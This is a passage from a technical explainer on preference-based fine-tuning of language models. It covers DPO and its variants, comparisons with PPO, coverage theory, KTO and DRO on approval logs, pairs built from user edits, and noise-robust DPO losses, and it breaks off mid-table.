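*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* uses pairs that people judged equally good, which developers usually discard. This requires a preference model that assigns a probability to ties. For example, if gap is A's reward minus B's, A could win with probability σ(gap − 1) and B with probability σ(−gap − 1), with the remaining probability assigned to a tie. When the rewards are equal, the chance of a tie is 46%. Training on ties pulls the two rewards together, as in the 2017 method. KTO, another variant, doesn't need pairs.

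Papers that propose variants of DPO usually report that the variants beat it, but independent comparisons are much less favourable. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method in their main experiments. After this tuning, every variant did about as well as DPO or worse. The most important difference was that losses that compare the two responses, as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO do, worked better than losses that raise or lower each response's probability separately.

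Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants, five times each, and tested the results on grade-school maths problems. DPO averaged 49.8%, and no variant was significantly better after correction for the number of comparisons. ORPO came closest with 53.9%. Its advantage may come from imitating good answers, since supervised fine-tuning alone scored 54.4% in a related experiment. SimPO was clearly worse at 38.2%, but with a 7-billion-parameter model it scored 85.8%, compared with 83.9% for DPO.

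Li's SimPO result at the smaller size may be due more to the settings than to the method. All the variants ran with β = 0.1, and SimPO had a margin of 0.5. Even if the chosen response's average log-probability per token is 1 higher than the rejected response's, which is a large gap, multiplying by β reduces the difference to 0.1, far short of the margin. The SimPO paper reports that a β of 10 works better for some models. Mahadik and colleagues found that even for plain DPO, the best learning rate changes with model size, and good settings for one dataset do not carry over to another. A variant can therefore beat DPO, or lose to it, only because one of them had better settings.

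## DPO compared with reinforcement learning on a reward model

Comparisons of DPO with PPO usually change two things at once. PPO has a separate reward model, and it trains on on-policy data, meaning responses that the current policy has just written. DPO has no separate reward model and trains on fixed pairs. Developers can make these two choices independently, which gives four combinations:

| | Fixed responses | Fresh responses |
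|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Reward-weighted regression, Distilled DPO | PPO, online DPO with a reward model as judge |
| No reward model | DPO, contrastive preference learning | SP3O, online DPO with a person as judge |

A reward model can score responses that already exist. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) discusses offline reward-weighted regression, in which the policy learns to imitate each response in the dataset with a weight of exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward. At β = 1, a response whose reward is 2 higher than another's has 7.4 times the weight. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares its own methods with a baseline called distilled DPO, which makes the gap between two responses' implicit rewards match the gap between their numerical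 scores. If the scores are almost equal, distilled DPO keeps the implicit rewards close, whereas DPO pushes them apart.

Learning from clips of behaviour, as the 2017 method did, is also possible without a reward model. Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, assumes that people judge clips by regret. If the objective includes a bonus for varied actions, weighted by α, the optimal advantage of an action equals α times its log-probability under the best policy. The method therefore sums the policy's log-probabilities over each clip and uses these sums in the Bradley–Terry formula. If α is 1 and the policy gives the actions in one clip a combined probability of 0.36 and those in another 0.12, the predicted preference for the first clip is 75%.

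*SP3O* collects new comparisons throughout training. The current policy acts, the system cuts its behaviour into clips and pairs them at random, and a judge compares each pair several times. The log-odds of the judgements estimate how much better one clip is than the other. Training then changes the probability of a clip's actions in proportion to that estimate, using PPO's limit on the size of each update. The judge has to guess more about what happens next when clips are very short, but can make fewer comparisons in the same viewing time when they are long.

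When runs were longest, SP3O with a suitable clip length beat online DPO, which compared complete runs, on three simulated robots. It also made GPT-J's text less toxic than online DPO did for a given KL divergence. A program made all the judgements. On the robot tasks it judged every pair 50 times, so runs of 1,000 steps cut into 20-step clips would need about 11 million judgements, which makes the method practical only where feedback is very easy to obtain.

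### Coverage

Coverage is how well the responses in a dataset represent those a trained policy might produce. For pairs drawn from the reference policy, *The Importance of Online Data* defines it using C, the largest value of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over all prompts and responses. If the trained policy gives a response a probability of 0.5 and the reference policy gives it 0.001, C is at least 500. An error in that response's reward then counts 500 times as much in an average over the trained policy's responses as in an average over the data.

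The paper proves that a policy's shortfall on the RLHF objective is at most proportional to C × √ε. Here ε is the mean squared error of the fitted reward on responses from the reference policy, and C is a limit on how many times more probable a policy can make a response than the reference policy does. For DPO, this limit must hold for every possible policy, a condition called global coverage. For RLHF, it need only hold for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy, which is called local coverage. Global coverage is almost impossible to achieve for language. A 200-token response can easily have a probability of about 4 in 10²⁰ under the reference policy, so C exceeds 10¹⁹ and the guarantee is too loose to be useful. The local constant is smaller but can still be very large, because even a modest KL divergence allows a rare response to become many times more probable.

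A small example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B a probability of about 0.5 each, and response C a probability of one in a million. People compare only A and B, and prefer B 73% of the time. With β = 1, the right policy gives A 0.27 and B 0.73. As in the earlier three-response example, the DPO loss is the same for any policy with that ratio of B to A. One such policy gives A 0.027, B 0.073 and C 0.90, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 12.

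A reward model can be wrong about C too. Suppose it scores C three points higher than B. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of C against B by e³, or about 20, which still leaves C with a probability of only about 3 in 100,000. In general, if the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy is at most 2R/β. This bound loosens as β falls. At β = 0.1, the same error multiplies the odds by e³⁰, and the policy answers C almost every time. RLHF therefore has this theoretical advantage only if the reward model's scores are bounded and β is large enough for the bound to restrict the policy.

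The same paper tests a partial remedy. Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss on fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty on fresh responses, which need no labels. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarising Reddit posts, this reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44% to 50.5%, with GPT-4 as judge. PPO's published win rate was still higher, so DPO's lack of this penalty probably explains only part of the difference between DPO and PPO.

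A network also generalises to responses outside the data, sometimes usefully. Suppose A, B and C are summaries that range from vague to specific, the network represents B as halfway between the other two, and each starts with a probability of one third. People again compare only A and B, and prefer B 73% of the time. With β = 1, DPO raises B's log-odds over A by 1, and the shared representation also raises C's log-odds over B by 1. The probabilities of A, B and C become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. A and B both lose probability to C, which nobody compared with either of them. This is an improvement if people like C better than B, but a mistake if they find C too detailed.

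### Online and iterative DPO

Developers can improve coverage without giving up the DPO loss, by collecting new pairs as the policy changes:

1. The current policy writes two or more responses to each prompt.
2. A judge compares them. The judge can be a person, another language model, a reward model or an automatic test.
3. The best and worst responses become a preference pair.
4. The policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss.
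5. The updated policy writes new responses, and the process repeats.

Online DPO repeats these steps for each small batch of prompts. Iterative DPO uses a large set of prompts in each round and may need only three or four rounds. If the judge is a reward model, either method has both of PPO's main features but needs no value network.

The developer must also decide whether to update the reference policy between rounds. Suppose the rewards stay the same, and each round starts with the previous round's policy as its reference and reaches its optimum. Each round then multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so k rounds produce the same policy as a single round with β/k. In the earlier three-response example with β = 1, the best response's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.53 after one round and 0.80 after two, the same as after one round with β = 0.5. β therefore limits how far the policy moves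 in each round, but not how far it moves in total.

### Head-to-head studies

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared PPO with basic and iterative DPO. On Anthropic's conversation data, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of comparisons and basic DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%.

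In a safety task, DPO's results depended heavily on how well the starting model matched the preference data. A model trained on general instructions gave safe responses 55% of the time after DPO. First training the model to imitate the dataset's safe responses raised this to 72%, and also removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 81%. Iterative DPO reached 99.9% after four rounds and PPO reached 99.5%, but PPO's responses scored much higher for helpfulness on a separate scoring model.

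The largest differences were in programming. Before this training, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of CodeContests, a set of competition problems. It solved 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after basic DPO, which left it writing meaningless code. The basic DPO pairs came from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset instead of the model's own attempts. PPO's reward came from running the programs on test cases, so this result is not evidence about learned reward models. It supports training on fresh responses, though iterative DPO also used them and still made the model worse.

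PPO needed careful tuning to get these results. On easy problems from APPS, another set of programming problems, a basic version of PPO cut the share solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference policy raised it to 44.4%. Xu and colleagues examined these settings one at a time, but for DPO they mainly varied the data and the starting model, so a better-tuned DPO might have narrowed the gap.

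Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller difference. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with both methods on each of five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each. PPO's average score across 11 benchmarks was higher on all five datasets, but only by 0.7 points overall. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered much more, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

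One of those datasets came from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote on pairs of responses. Training on its 2023 votes lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic responses. PPO did less harm than DPO here, but using a separate reward model did not stop the policy from learning what the voters preferred.

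Tajwar and colleagues studied when it helps to train a policy on fresh responses. On artificial tasks with known rewards, they varied how old the responses were when the policy trained on them. When the reward favoured very short responses, which the reference policy rarely produced, fresher responses led to faster learning and higher reward. Freshness made little difference when the reward favoured responses of average length. Fresh responses also helped on a more realistic task, in which a reward model stood in for human preferences.

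They also separated the effect of sampling fresh responses during training from the effect of making bad responses less likely, which DPO and PPO both do but plain imitation does not. Each generally improved on imitating fixed responses, and they found the two benefits complementary. This supports online DPO, which does both. It also suggests that basic DPO is adequate when the reference policy already writes good responses fairly often.

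### Why two stages might beat one

PPO's advantage over DPO is puzzling, because its reward model is trained on the same comparisons as DPO. The responses that the policy generates during training add no human judgements, and fitting a reward model to the comparisons can only lose information. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods produce the same policy if the policy and the reward model can express the same rewards and training is perfect.

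They then looked for the cause of the difference in practice, using Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They compared offline and online versions of DPO, with the same loss, settings and number of training steps. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. For the online version, a reward model fitted to those comparisons ranked 25 newly generated summaries per prompt, and the policy trained on pairs of the top and bottom ones. One round of online training beat offline DPO by about 10 to 12 percentage points, with GPT-4o as judge. It also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new human labels.

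Several explanations fitted the results poorly. Both versions penalised movement from a reference policy in the same way, so a weaker penalty in DPO could not account for the whole gap. Nearly tripling the number of training prompts for the online version barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimisation easier. Online training also improved the DPO policy when all the original pairs came from a single model. The separate reward model did predict held-out choices better than DPO's implicit reward, but this does not explain why it learned more from the same data.

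Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, a reward model only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction. If networks learn simple rules from fewer examples, the reward model will need less data than the policy to become accurate. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

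If this account is right, the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. When summaries were two words long, online training improved the DPO policy by only about one percentage point. It gave no improvement when the reward was word overlap with a hidden human-written summary, since judging that overlap requires knowing the hidden text. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked good summaries about as well as reward models of the same size as the policy, which suggests judging summaries is fairly simple.

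These results could have other explanations. A reward model cannot accurately score overlap with a text it has never seen, so online training may have failed in that test simply because the reward model was inaccurate. Two-word summaries may leave little to improve. All the experiments concerned summarisation, and none directly measured how complex the reward or the policy was.

A stronger objection comes from the route-finding experiment by Razin and colleagues, in which a model learned to recognise correct routes without writing one. An implicit reward can therefore learn to judge answers without the policy learning to write them, which is evidence against the idea that DPO must solve the harder problem first. Their own explanation, that implicit rewards depend more on particular words, does not rely on that idea.

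The equality that Swamy and colleagues prove and the coverage results rest on different assumptions, which is why they also seem to conflict. Swamy and colleagues assume that the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, including extreme ones for responses nobody compared. The coverage argument assumes that a reward model's scores are bounded and that DPO's implicit rewards are not. Real reward models are closer to the second case, since developers often clip or normalise their scores. Both effects could contribute to PPO's advantage, as could differences in what each network can express, which *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* emphasises.

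### Where developers use DPO now

Most recent recipes that include DPO use it as one stage among several. In Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, it follows supervised fine-tuning and comes before reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, such as whether a maths answer is correct. An AI model labels the preference pairs, and some of the responses come from the model in training. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, lists several later examples in his lecture:

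| Model | Date | Use of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 | July 2025 | On reasoning traces, after supervised fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | On reasoning traces, after supervised fine-tuning |
| LFM2 | November 2025 | Length-normalised, on partly fresh data, before reinforcement learning on checkable rewards |
| Nemotron 3 | December 2025 | Combined with a loss that classifies responses as good or bad, on data scored by a generative reward model |

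For Olmo 3, the chosen response can come from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Each pair is labelled on the assumption that the larger model's response is better, so nobody has to judge the pairs individually. Lambert cites research suggesting that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than which models wrote them.

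Such pairs are far from on-policy, so their success may seem surprising given the studies above. Lambert thinks DPO works particularly well in recipes like Olmo's, where the training data comes from many stronger models, and may help less in others. He thinks most large developers have the engineering resources to use methods with higher peak performance.

Reinforcement learning has become the main method for tasks with checkable answers, especially maths and programming. Swamy and colleagues point to OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two reasoning models trained by on-policy reinforcement learning. An automatic check replaces the learned reward model, and newer algorithms also remove the value network. One of these, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average (Liu, Fang and colleagues, *A Survey of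 Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). If one of four attempts passes a test worth 1 point, the average is 0.25, so training reinforces the successful attempt and discourages the other three.

With these changes, reinforcement learning no longer needs two of the four networks that made PPO compute-intensive, which removes much of DPO's original advantage in simplicity. DPO still takes less compute because the policy does not have to generate responses during training. It also works where no automatic check exists, such as for tone or the usefulness of advice. There, both DPO and a learned reward model depend on someone's recorded preferences.

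## What an approval log records and how it becomes preference pairs

Preference pairs are expensive when a developer has to pay people to compare responses. A company with a product in use already has similar data in its approval log, which records what people accepted or rejected as they worked. A typical entry consists of a prompt, one response and a yes or a no. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that such data is far more abundant than pairs, because users produce it themselves.

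An entry in an approval log contains less information than a comparison does. The user saw only one response, so nobody knows what they compared it with. It may have been an earlier answer, a vague idea of a good one, or the effort of doing the job by hand. The user also wrote the prompt and often knows more about what they wanted than they typed, whereas a hired labeller has only the text. Most often the user doesn't react at all, which is as hard to interpret as silence from Knox and Stone's trainers was in 2009.

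### The question behind the click

Approval covers several different acts:

| Kind of log | What the person does | The question they are answering |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Clicks thumbs up or thumbs down | Was this good or bad enough to be worth a click? |
| Code suggestions | Presses a key to accept, or carries on typing | Is accepting this quicker than writing it myself? |
| Edits | Changes part of a draft and keeps the rest | What must I change before I can use this? |
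| Merged changes | Adds a proposed change to a shared project | Is this fit to go in now? |
| Permission prompts | Allows or blocks an action by an AI agent | May it do this? |

In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,329 logged suggestions from a large technology company. Each suggestion appears as grey text in the developer's editor, and a single keystroke accepts it. Some developers accept a suggestion that is nearly right and then fix it, so the log also tracks what happens to the code afterwards. Rejections are ambiguous too, because developers told the company that they turned down suggestions for reasons unrelated to the code, when the suggestions arrived too slowly or interrupted them too often.

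Merging a change is a more considered decision, but it depends on more than the change itself. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a contributor's record of accepted changes strongly predicted whether their next one would be accepted.

Answers to permission prompts are the approval records least like preferences. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products ask users to approve individual actions, such as writing a file or running a command. A request to reorganise some login code can trigger dozens of these prompts. The user answers before seeing the result, and decides whether to allow the action, not whether it is the best next step. Clicking "always allow" also approves later actions that the user never sees. Training on these answers as if they were preferences would mostly teach an agent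 which actions people permit.

### When two approvals make a valid pair

To build a pair for DPO, a developer takes a response that someone approved and one that someone rejected, and labels them chosen and rejected. This is sometimes exactly right. Suppose the log-odds that a person approves response y to prompt x are

r(x, y) + c,

where r is the reward and c is the person's leniency on that prompt, meaning how readily they approve a response of a given quality. The person judges A and B separately and approves them with probabilities P(A) and P(B). They approve only A with probability P(A) × (1 − P(B)), and only B with probability P(B) × (1 − P(A)). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that A is the approved one:

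exp(r(x, A) + c) / exp(r(x, B) + c) = exp(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

When the person approves exactly one of the two responses, their leniency cancels out, and the chance that they approved A is σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Test designers use the same step to compare the difficulty of two exam questions without knowing how able each student is.

Here is the calculation for a response A with a reward of 1 and a response B with a reward of 0:

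| | Strict (c = −2) | Neutral (c = 0) | Lenient (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of approving A | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| Chance of approving B | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Chance of approving exactly one | 32% | 50% | 16% |
| Chance that it is A | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Leniency changes how many usable pairs the log contains, but not what they imply about A and B.

The result requires the same prompt, the same leniency and independent judgements. The most natural source of such pairs is a retry, where a user rejects one response, asks for another and approves that. The later response wins every such pair, but the formula still holds if the same model writes both responses independently. A is then as likely to come first as B, so the pair in which A wins still arises in proportion to P(A) × (1 − P(B)). The formula fails if the retry goes to a stronger model or if the model's context includes the rejected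 attempt. In those cases, DPO learns to favour whatever distinguishes second attempts from first ones. The formula also fails if a bad first response makes the second look better than it is.

Most prompts in a log have only one response, so developers are tempted to pair judgements from different users. When exactly one response in such a pair is approved, the log-odds that it is A equal A's reward minus B's, plus the leniency of A's judge minus that of B's. Suppose A's reward is higher by 1, and a strict user (c = −2) judges A while a lenient user (c = 2) judges B. The chance that the approved response is A is then σ(1 − 4), or 5%. With the users swapped, it is σ(1 + 4), or 99%. If responses are assigned to users at random, A wins 57% of the resulting pairs instead of 73%, and the apparent reward gap shrinks from 1 to 0.3. But if stricter users tend to get the better model, for example,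 the errors don't average out, and the worse response can come out ahead.

Leniency probably varies this much. In Jiang and colleagues' data, accepted suggestions came disproportionately from developers and projects that had accepted a larger share of earlier ones. A small neural network used such features to predict each decision before the suggestion appeared. On a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, it was right 92% of the time, while a 32-billion-parameter language model was right about half the time. The developer's past acceptance rate was one of the two most useful features. Some of the difference in acceptance rates may reflect the quality of the suggestions, since the tool could work better on some people's code.

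### Pairs across prompts

Users are also more lenient about some prompts than others. Suppose a mediocre answer to an easy question has r = 0 and c = 2, and a good answer to a hard question has r = 1 and c = −2, with both rewards on a scale an expert could apply to either. Users approve the first 88% of the time and the second 27%. If they approve exactly one, it is the mediocre answer 95% of the time. Training on such pairs makes the good answer less probable relative to other answers to the hard question, because users rarely approve any answer to that question.

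DPO would have trouble with these pairs even if leniency never varied. Its derivation relied on the term β ln Z(x) being the same for both responses. For response A to prompt x₁ and response B to prompt x₂, the reward difference is

r(x₁, A) − r(x₂, B) = implicit reward of A − implicit reward of B + β ln Z(x₁) − β ln Z(x₂),

and the last two terms no longer cancel.

Suppose β is 1 and each prompt has two responses that the reference policy makes equally likely. On the first prompt, both responses have a reward of 3. The best policy keeps them equally likely, so their implicit rewards are 0 and ln Z is 3. On the second prompt, the rewards are 0 and 1, the implicit rewards under the best policy are −0.62 and 0.38, and ln Z is 0.62. People should prefer either response to the first prompt over the better response to the second 88% of the time, because the reward gap is 2, but the best policy's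 implicit rewards predict only 41%. To reduce this mismatch, DPO lowers the probability of the better response to the second prompt. It can raise the probability of one response to the first prompt only by lowering the other's, which is just as good. Training on these labels therefore moves the policy away from the optimum, even though the labels are correct.

A separate reward model doesn't have this problem, because it can assign any score to any response. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that comparisons across prompts can be more useful than comparisons within one. In their account, one annotator compares both items directly, adds a personal bias to each item's reward and chooses the higher total. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if the difference between the two biases has a standard logistic distribution, a bell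 curve centred on zero. Two separate approvals made with different leniency break that condition.

In *Relative Preference Optimization*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested cross-prompt pairs in a DPO-style loss by comparing each chosen response with the rejected responses to all the prompts in the same small batch. On Anthropic's conversation data, with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and GPT-4 as judge, ordinary DPO won 72% of comparisons with the dataset's chosen responses. Giving every cross-prompt pair equal weight lowered this to 68%. Giving more weight to pairs with similar prompts raised it to 79%, or 75% when the method ignored which responses had originally been paired. They justify comparing responses across similar prompts by arguing that Z should be nearly equal for those prompts. The dataset's labels came from people who had compared two responses to the same prompt,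 so leniency did not affect them. In a real approval log, prompts would also have to be similar in how readily people approve the answers.

### KTO: learning from single approvals

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) avoids pairs altogether. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let s be the log-ratio ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). The loss is

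λ₊ × [1 − σ(β(s − z₀))] for an approved response, and

λ₋ × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − s))] for a rejected one.

Training pushes the score s of an approved response above the reference point z₀ and that of a rejected response below it. With both weights at 1, β = 0.1, z₀ = 2 and s = 12, the loss is 0.27 if the user approved the response and 0.73 if they rejected it.

In theory z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, which is the average of s over the policy's own responses. If the policy raises s indiscriminately, z₀ rises too and the loss doesn't improve. Sampling responses to measure z₀ would be slow, so KTO matches each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt, averages the log-ratios and replaces a negative average with zero. Every example in the batch shares this estimate. Removing z₀ lowered the score on a test of grade-school maths by four percentage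 points.

The weights λ₊ and λ₋ compensate for unequal numbers of approvals and rejections. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the ratio of λ₊ × approvals to λ₋ × rejections between 1 and 1.5. With one approval for every ten rejections, λ₋ could be 1 and λ₊ between 10 and 15. They found this range by experiment, and suggest a ratio below 1 where avoiding bad responses matters more than producing good ones.

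KTO also differs from DPO in how it weights surprising labels. DPO gives the most weight to labels that contradict its implicit rewards. KTO weights each label in proportion to σ(u) × σ(−u), where u is β(s − z₀). This product is 0.25 when u is 0 but 0.007 when u is 5 or −5. An approval that looks like a mistake therefore has little effect on KTO training, but so does a correct label that is hard for the policy to learn.

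Leniency, however, does not cancel in KTO. If people approve a response a share p of the time, the part of the expected loss that depends on the policy is

[ (1 − p) × λ₋ − p × λ₊ ] × σ(u).

With equal weights, training pushes a response up whenever p is above 50% and down whenever it is below. Unlike in DPO, the push never reaches a balance point. In the earlier table, KTO would push both A and B up for the lenient user and down for the strict one. It pushes A up harder, or down less hard, so A initially gains on B in either case. But where people are strict, probability shifts towards responses that nobody has judged. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related result about adding to the reward an amount that depends only on the prompt, which in an approval log includes leniency. With the reference point fixed, this changes the values KTO assigns to responses, but not the Bradley–Terry preferences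 or the best policy. They offer this as a possible reason for KTO's good results with human judges.

Those results show that KTO did about as well as DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, when both followed supervised fine-tuning and GPT-4 was the judge. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still beat its DPO counterpart after the researchers discarded 90% of the approved responses. They also trained Mistral with KTO on only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. It won 63% of comparisons with the dataset's own good responses, against 60% for DPO on the full pairs, though the margin of error was nearly four points. Yin and colleagues got more mixed results on Anthropic's data, where KTO beat DPO on two Llama 2 models but lost on Mistral by 61% to 72%.

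The researchers tested KTO on "approvals" they made by splitting up preference pairs, not on an approval log. An approved response was one that had beaten an alternative to the same prompt, so hard prompts started with as many approvals as easy ones. Users approve responses to hard prompts less often.

Richemond and colleagues object that KTO treats Z as the same for every prompt in a batch. Their alternative, direct reward optimisation (DRO), trains a second network V(x) to estimate β ln Z(x), and minimises

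½ × ( reward − V(x) − β × s )²,

where the reward can be 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down. V(x) can also absorb much of the leniency, because it rises on prompts where people approve nearly everything. The cancellation is incomplete, since DRO works with approval rates and not log-odds. A and B are 23 points apart for the neutral user in the table but only 7 for the lenient one, so DRO would separate them less. V(x) also has to generalise well, because a log rarely contains many responses to one prompt.

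With Google's PaLM 2 as judge, DRO beat KTO in 63% of comparisons on a model with 770 million parameters and 57.5% on one with 3 billion. DRO had an advantage because it trained on numerical scores, while KTO used only whether each score was above the batch average. In a cleaner test that changed only DRO, using one value of V for a whole batch lowered its win rate against the starting model from 77% to 72%, so letting V vary does seem useful.

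Another option is to collect a few real comparisons alongside the log. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) uses a small set of pairs to find a reward threshold that separates good responses from bad, then uses that threshold to label many unpaired responses.

### Pairs from corrections

When a user rewrites a response instead of just rejecting it, the log contains a preference pair, with the user's version as chosen and the model's as rejected. Both answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels, and one person judged both, so differences in leniency between users don't affect the comparison. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) applied this to human corrections of machine translations. The starting model gave the corrected version a higher average log-probability per token in 58% of English–German test pairs. Training on the pairs with IPO or a similar loss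 raised that share to as much as 68%, while training the model to imitate the corrections did not significantly improve it.

These pairs differ from the usual kind because the model wrote only one of the two responses. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, work out when the Bradley–Terry formula still applies. Their condition, the balance equation, concerns how often users would turn response y into y′ and the reverse:

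P(y becomes y′) / P(y′ becomes y) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x).

A pair containing y and y′ can arise in two ways. Either the model writes y and the user changes it to y′, or the model writes y′ and the user changes it to y. Multiplying each edit probability by the chance that the reference policy writes the original gives the odds that y′ is the user's version:

[ π\*(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x) ] / [ π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

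The logarithm of this is the reward gap divided by β, so the formula holds with rewards measured in units of β. In practice, though, a model hardly ever writes a user's exact correction unprompted, and if it did, the user would hardly ever change it back to the original response. The log then contains edits in only one direction, with the correction always preferred, so no finite reward gap minimises the DPO loss.

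Misra and colleagues tested DPO on edits by a simulated user, a language model with hidden preferences about style. A thorough user edited each response to meet every preference, while a partial user fixed only a random few. The researchers then measured how much editing the trained model's responses still needed from a thorough user, as edit distance relative to the length of the response (lower is better):

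| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO plus imitation | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation works badly when users fix only some of the faults, because the model learns to copy the rest. DPO needs only the edited version to be better than the original, and it worked better than imitation on partial edits. But on summaries with thorough edits it did worse than no training, and its policies tended to repeat text until they hit the length limit, even after the researchers tuned the settings. Likelihood displacement may be part of the reason, since the network probably represents a correction and its original in similar ways. Adding the imitation loss to DPO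 gave by far the best summaries, but when the edits were partial it gave worse emails than DPO alone.

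## Random error and systematic bias in the labels

A preference pair can meet every condition in the previous section and still have the wrong label. One user might press the wrong key, and another might approve an answer because it is flattering. Both errors look the same in the log, but they affect training very differently.

Let r be the reward the developer wants to teach. If people's choices followed r alone, they would choose response A over response B with probability P = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)). Random error reverses each label with a fixed probability ε, the flip rate, whatever the responses contain. In the log, A then wins with probability

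(1 − ε) × P + ε × (1 − P) = (1 − 2ε) × P + ε.

Label bias is an amount b(x, y) that depends on the response and shifts the log-odds of the choice. With bias, A wins with probability

σ( r(x, A) + b(x, A) − r(x, B) − b(x, B) ).

If the bias b is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels out, as one user's leniency did. Suppose A and B are equally good. Random error leaves A's recorded win rate at 50% however high ε is, but a bias of 0.5 towards A raises it to 62%.

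Much of what researchers call noise is partly bias. *RE-PO* lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, varying expertise and low-effort feedback as causes of label noise. Someone who clicks without reading produces random error, but a lack of expertise produces bias because people without it are more likely to fall for the same wrong answers.

### What random error does

With a flip rate ε of 0.1, a true preference of 80% appears in the log as 74%. Flipping shrinks the distance from 50% by a factor of 1 − 2ε, here from 30 points to 24, so the better response still wins most of the time as long as ε is below 0.5. Collecting more labels brings the recorded rate closer to 74%, not 80%, but it does make it clearer which response is better.

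The fitted reward gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05. Larger gaps shrink more. A preference of 99% appears as 89%, which cuts the gap from 4.6 to 2.1. No fitted gap can exceed 2.2, because even a unanimous preference appears as 90%. A policy trained on these labels shifts towards the preferred responses, but by too little.

### Conservative and robust DPO

Let u be the implicit reward of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser, and let L(u) = −ln σ(u) be the ordinary DPO loss. If the label were reversed, the loss would be L(−u). Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed conservative DPO in 2023, which mixes the two:

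(1 − ε) × L(u) + ε × L(−u).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead and rescale:

[ (1 − ε) × L(u) − ε × L(−u) ] / (1 − 2ε).

On average, robust DPO has the same loss on labels flipped with probability ε as DPO has on clean ones. A pair with its correct label has the DPO loss L(u). The log records that label correctly with probability 1 − ε and reverses it with probability ε. Averaging the robust loss over both cases cancels the terms in L(−u) and leaves L(u) with the factor [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which equals 1.

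Christiano and colleagues (2017) allowed for 10% of answers being random. Half of those are right by chance, so the flip rate ε is 5%, and their loss is −ln[ (1 − ε) × σ(u) + ε × σ(−u) ].

The table compares the four losses at ε = 0.1. The first column gives the preference each loss fits when the log shows 74%, and the other columns give the weight of a single label in the gradient.

| | Fitted preference | Weight at u = −5 | Weight at u = 0 | Weight at u = 5 |
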